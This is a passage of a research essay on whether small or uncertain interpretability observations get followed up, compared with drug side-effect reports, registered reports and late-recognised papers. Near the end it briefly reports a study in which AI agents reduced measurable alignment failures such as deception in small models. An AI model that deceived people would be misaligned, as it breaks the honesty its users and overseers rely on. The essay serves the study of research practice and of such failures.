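Even after an anomaly is well described, someone still has to test an explanation for it. Interpretability researchers have several places to publish observations that are too small or uncertain for a full paper, but the only evidence that anyone follows these up is individual examples. Researchers in medicine, psychology and citation analysis have counted many more cases, and most of their results are discouraging.

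### Short articles and lab notes

In 2020, Distill, an online machine learning journal, started a "thread" of short articles on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the connections between them. *Zoom In*, the essay that named polysemantic neurons, opened the series. Distill described the articles as early-stage exploratory research. It invited experts in neighbouring fields to comment on them and ran a public chat channel where anyone could suggest an article or ask for a small project.

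*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021), one of the articles, began with an anomaly in networks such as InceptionV1. These networks slide small grids of weights across a photograph, layer after layer. In the last of these layers, the weights form horizontal stripes not seen elsewhere in the network, although no single weight is unusual. Ludwig Schubert came across the stripes by accident and took them for a bug. The article describes how the group found out what affected them.

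The researchers trained a simplified network and changed one thing at a time. When they rotated every training photograph by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so a numerical error was an unlikely cause. They suspected that the stripes preserve information about height in the picture. The network ends by averaging each feature over all positions, which discards its location. The stripes disappeared when they removed this averaging, but the comparison was imperfect because the final layer then had 49 times as many weights and the network fitted its training photographs too closely. When they averaged only along each row, which keeps the height, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but, to their surprise, remained in the one before. They then retrained three standard networks without the averaging step, and the stripes disappeared in two of them but not in VGG19.

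Petrov and colleagues reported the exception and the surprising result, and listed further experiments they had discussed but not run. They also thanked members of the chat channel for comments on a draft. They made no practical recommendation, so the work would have been hard to publish at a conference that expects one. However, the format depended on volunteers, and Distill announced a hiatus in July 2021, three months after the article appeared.

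Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short notes on its results. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said it would probably never write a paper about some of them. In one note, team members describe trying to reproduce the tables in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that list the simple word patterns a one-layer transformer has learned. The outcome was unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. In the best runs, 25 to 75 per cent of the entries made sense, and the team members advise being suspicious of any table with less than about 10 per cent. This is little material for a paper, but anyone trying to repeat the result needs to know it.

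It is harder to show that such notes lead to new research. In the same issue, Chris Olah discussed the "dark matter" of neural networks. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model might have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them perhaps too rare to find.

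Three months later, Engels and colleagues used the same term in the title of their study of reconstruction errors. But they meant all the variance an autoencoder leaves unexplained, including any part not caused by missing features. They also named a different starting point, the constant term Gao and colleagues had found in the error curve. The shared term is therefore poor evidence that the note prompted the study.

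The influence in the other direction is clearer. Engels and others had found features that span several dimensions, with their values arranged in a circle. In response, Olah separated two claims that *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated as one: that every feature is a single direction, and that features add up when they occur together and grow in length as they become more intense. Olah considered the second claim much more important, and admitted that the team had promised in 2022 to publish an appendix on multidimensional features but never did.

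Other researchers read these notes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) cites Olah's note on linear representations, as well as two forum posts about whether autoencoders find a model's true features. But the research on drug reactions shows that a claim can be cited without anyone having tested it.

### Forums, lists, workshops and system cards

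Forum posts on two anomalies led to quick follow-up. The posts on glitch tokens got a response within days, and two groups re-examined Wes Gurnee's result on reconstruction errors within months. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's post as especially relevant to their work. Readers could test both findings themselves by typing a string or recomputing a ratio. But these posts are well known because people responded to them, so they provide little evidence of how often a typical post gets a response.

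Research teams also use forums for results they would otherwise leave out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a set of short pieces that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper". One piece covers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden state to change what it writes. In the largest GPT-2, a single autoencoder feature for anger worked better than an existing steering vector for anger. For a vector about weddings, the autoencoder's copy worked slightly worse than the original, so a reader who saw only the anger result would overestimate the method.

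Open-problem lists present questions for others to answer. Neel Nanda's series of posts *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) suggested projects and rated their difficulty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) sets out broader questions for the whole field. Such lists can bring a puzzle to people with time to work on it, but only if the compilers know about it and think it worth solving.

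Two workshop series, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, publish work that did not turn out as hoped. They cover only some anomalies, because a negative result usually means that an expected effect failed to appear, and many anomalies are effects that nobody was looking for. In 2019, for example, Vig had a tool that drew attention weights and found an odd pattern in the drawings, but had no failed experiment to report.

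A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests, published when the model is released. Some now draw on the model's internals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions that the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. A puzzle in a system card can reach many readers, but if the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't examine hidden states and follow-up depends on the developer. The early work on sinks and outliers used BERT and GPT-2, which anyone could download.

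### What happened to published warnings about drugs

Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a new side effect often publish a case report, which describes one or a few patients. Like a report of an anomaly, it records something unexpected so that others can investigate. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) collected such reports from the 1997 issues of five medical journals, leaving out reactions that were already known. They then looked for later studies in citation records and a medical database for 2003.

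Of 63 suspected reactions, 52 (83 per cent) had received no further detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three cases. Some warnings still reached doctors through two standard British reference works. For the 48 drugs listed in these works, one had added the suspected reaction in 15 cases and the other in 7. Later research supported only one of the added reactions in each work. Without follow-up, readers may treat a suspicion as established or never hear of it.

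Reporting has since become much easier. Health authorities collect reports of side effects in large databases, which researchers can search using disproportionality analysis. This method compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about others. If 3 per cent of the reports on one drug mention hearing loss, compared with 1 per cent of the reports on other drugs, the threefold difference may count as a signal, although nobody knows how many people took the drug or what else was wrong with them.

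Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up on 56 signals of this kind, involving 24 drugs. The papers that reported them had a median of seven citations, but none of the citing papers evaluated the suspected reaction in detail. A separate database search found no studies that confirmed a signal and one that found no link between antiviral drugs and harm to pregnancies. The search took place in June 2023, so the newest signals had had less than two years to be studied. Even so, citations were a poor measure of follow-up.

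Albrecht, Meves and Bigby (2005) found that many case reports and case series in *The Lancet* were followed by clinical trials on the same subject. A prominent journal may bring a report to more readers, but its editors also choose the reports that look most important. The reports also did not necessarily prompt the later trials.

Follow-up can also be part of the reporting process. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* describes a hospital programme that tracked patients after suspected drug reactions that nobody had recorded before. Doctors ran further tests in more than 80 per cent of cases. The new information strengthened or ruled out the suspected link to the drug in almost one case in four. Only 3.7 per cent of cases contributed to a formal safety signal, so most of the benefit was better information about individual patients.

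These rates probably don't apply directly to interpretability. Follow-up should be more common there because researchers can overwrite an activation in an open model within minutes, while testing a drug reaction takes many patients and often years. Anyone can also load the same checkpoint and run the same text, whereas a case report describes an event that may never recur. But regulators and drug companies have a duty to watch for harm from medicines, and nobody has a similar duty to investigate an odd neuron. In both fields, researchers can publish and cite a claim without anyone testing it.

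### Accepting a study before its results are known

Researchers may also hesitate to follow up a puzzle because they expect journals won't publish a disappointing answer. Registered reports are meant to reduce this problem. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the question and method, and the journal decides whether to publish.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared all 71 registered reports in psychology that they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

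Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication and less of the flexible analysis that produces false positives are plausible reasons for the difference. Because nobody randomly assigned studies to formats, part of the gap could also come from which questions researchers chose to study in each one. Psychologists may use registered reports more often for claims they already doubt, such as replications of disputed findings.

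Registered reports suit follow-up studies better than first reports of an anomaly, because researchers can't register a hypothesis about something they haven't noticed yet. Bondarenko and colleagues, for example, could have registered their test of the no-op hypothesis, and a journal would then have published it even if gates had made no difference to the extreme activations. That result would have been just as useful to others working on outliers. But many interpretability experiments are quick, and a reviewer might take weeks to judge a plan that the researcher could carry out in an afternoon.

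### Papers that other fields discover late

Some reports receive little attention for years and then become influential. Citation researchers call such papers "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22 million papers from more than a century of science and social science. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real numbers fell below the line:

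B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations t years after publication, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. If citations grow steadily, B is 0. A paper with no citations in years 0 through 9 and 20 citations in year 10 has a B of 90.

They found that delay varies continuously, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Chance does not explain the most extreme cases. When they reshuffled the citations between physics papers while keeping the order in time, the highest B was 30, but in the actual data one physics paper from 1951 had a B of 1,722. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80 per cent got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, which describes what is now called principal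 component analysis, rose sharply only around 2002.

This fits the history of outliers and attention sinks, which became important when engineers working on quantisation and memory encountered them. The fit is loose, though, because Ke and colleagues assigned disciplines by journal, and their categories would probably put research on attention and research on quantisation together under computer science. Recognition also took decades for their best-known examples, compared with about four years for attention sinks. They left out almost 13 million papers that had no citations. Their study shows that late recognition happens at every scale, but it can't show how many useful observations nobody ever rediscovered.

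Ke and colleagues' findings suggest that a better journal or a more famous author may not be enough to get a paper followed up. In physics, the papers with the longest delays before recognition fall into a few topics and became popular together. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that a topic can be premature even when established scientists introduce it. Their examples include Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics. The optimiser's role in causing outliers may also have been a premature topic before 2021.

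### The case against chasing anomalies

Following up more puzzles is worthwhile only if the answers are useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that researchers spend too much effort on explaining surprising effects one at a time. They limit the argument to effects that rarely occur in practical applications, and discuss three:

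- Double descent: as a network gets more parameters, its error on new data falls, rises and then falls again.
- Grokking: a network fits its training data perfectly, but learns to handle new data only much later.
- The lottery ticket hypothesis: a large untrained network contains a small part that could be trained alone to the same accuracy.

By June 2025, the three papers that introduced double descent, grokking and lottery tickets had 7,272 citations between them, and 149 papers at one large conference in 2024 mentioned at least one of these effects. But the usual precautions against overfitting tend to remove double descent, researchers have seen grokking mainly on small artificial tasks, and finding a lottery ticket normally means training the large network first. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that if an effect causes no trouble in practice, an explanation that applies only to that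 effect may be worth no more than the solution to a puzzle.

To show how easily such explanations arise, they made one up. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' parameters, and counted the primes among them. In both cases the count closely followed the networks' performance on new data. This "theory" fits the observations it was built on, but there is no reason to expect it to predict anything else.

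Studying a surprising effect can have benefits well beyond explaining that effect, especially when it is used to test broad theories. Double descent was valuable because it seemed to contradict the standard view that beyond a certain size, larger models do worse on new data. Research on grokking led to better ways of tracking what a network has learned, and to the discovery of a numerical weakness in softmax.

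Jeffares and van der Schaar also answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is a good enough reason for research. They reply that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already know all this. They reply that many papers still explain an effect without connecting it to anything else. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which explanation will be useful. They reply that funders and researchers make such predictions all the time, and that a noisy estimate is better than a random one.

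This last reply doesn't apply to outliers and attention sinks as they are understood today, because both turned out to cause practical problems. But those problems were not obvious at first. Luo and colleagues gained little by removing BERT's outliers, and Vig did not know whether a null position would help a model's predictions. Anyone ranking puzzles by likely usefulness at the time would probably have put these two low on the list.

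These two examples suggest one way the estimates go wrong, though they are too few to refute the reply. People judge an observation by what their own field needs, but another field may turn out to need it.

The evidence better supports the distinction between narrow and broad explanations. The idea that one neuron might detect "something underwater" could at best have explained that neuron, while superposition applied to neurons in many networks and led to sparse autoencoders. Designers learned more from the experiments that changed softmax than from Ran-Milo and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2, because the experiments concerned something most language models share. A detailed account of a single case can still be a useful step towards a broader one.

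To help researchers pursue anomalies rather than only record them, Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend a shared catalogue of surprising effects, with good code for reproducing each one and a full description of when it occurs. They note that researchers now often have to rediscover or reimplement an effect before they can study it.

### False alarms and credit

More reports also mean more false alarms, as research on drug signals shows. Loke and colleagues point out that the databases are free and an online calculator gives a result within seconds, so anyone can run hundreds of comparisons and publish the ones that stand out. They cite two reviews of 100 such studies, which found that 40 per cent used causal language in their abstract or conclusion. In another comparison, of 125 side effects of six drugs, the signals agreed only weakly with the results of systematic reviews.

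Conditions are similar in interpretability, where public models and autoencoders are free and a dictionary may have millions of entries to search. If someone tests 10,000 entries for a link with some property of the text, about 500 will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The matched controls and random baselines in a good report would catch many of these, but someone has to run them, and a false report takes up the time of everyone who tries to reproduce it.

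The drug studies also show that checking only well-established cases can make a source of warnings look more reliable than it is. One study cited by Loke and colleagues found that database signals agreed well with other evidence, but it examined only 15 reactions, all serious and well established enough for European regulators to have acted on them. A history of neural network anomalies that became major findings has the same bias, because it omits the anomalies that didn't.

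Researchers have little reason to do this checking if they get no credit for it. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that conferences and journals should explicitly reward exploratory studies that describe an effect without explaining it. They add that people with few resources can do such work, because many of these effects can be studied in small networks with textbook knowledge. That makes it a sensible first project for a student, if it counts as a publication.

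Some small formats credit individual contributors. *Weight Banding* credits Schubert with finding the stripes and Michael Petrov with investigating them systematically. Each note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* has named authors, so others can cite it separately. In most papers, though, a person who notices something odd and passes it on gets at most a line in the acknowledgements. Nobody seems to have compared formats in interpretability as Scheel and colleagues did in psychology, so it is unknown whether more credit would produce more follow-up.

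### AI agents as follow-up researchers

If time is the main obstacle, AI systems could take over some of the work, and they already do parts of it. For a note in its 2024 updates, Anthropic tested whether features are active whenever their concept is present, which is harder to check than whether the concept is present when they are active. Researchers had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets. The ratings mostly agreed with human spot checks, and they showed that single features did not fully match the broad concepts the team had assigned to them. For the Golden Gate Bridge, however, the method found too few examples to give a result.

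Automated tools could also reduce the amount of material to inspect. A conversation turn of 1,000 tokens with 50 active features per token produces 50,000 feature activations. Anthropic's 2026 updates describe an autoencoder trained on the average hidden state of a whole turn, which would reduce the number to 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn in 77 per cent of cases. But they were less useful for distinguishing a turn from nine others, with a success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the per-token features. Averaging may also hide an oddity that affects a single token.

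Two studies from August 2026 bear on whether AI agents could do more of the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested models' judgement by having them choose between two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Newer models scored near or below chance when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November.

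Neither study involved unexplained observations inside a network, so they are only indirect evidence. They suggest that agents would be most useful once someone has turned a puzzle into a number that an experiment can change, such as kurtosis under different optimisers. Deciding which of many oddities deserves an experiment looks much harder for agents. They could also flood the field with easily produced, unverified signals, as online calculators did in drug safety. They may be better suited to checking, as the automated evaluator in *The Story is Not the Science* suggests.
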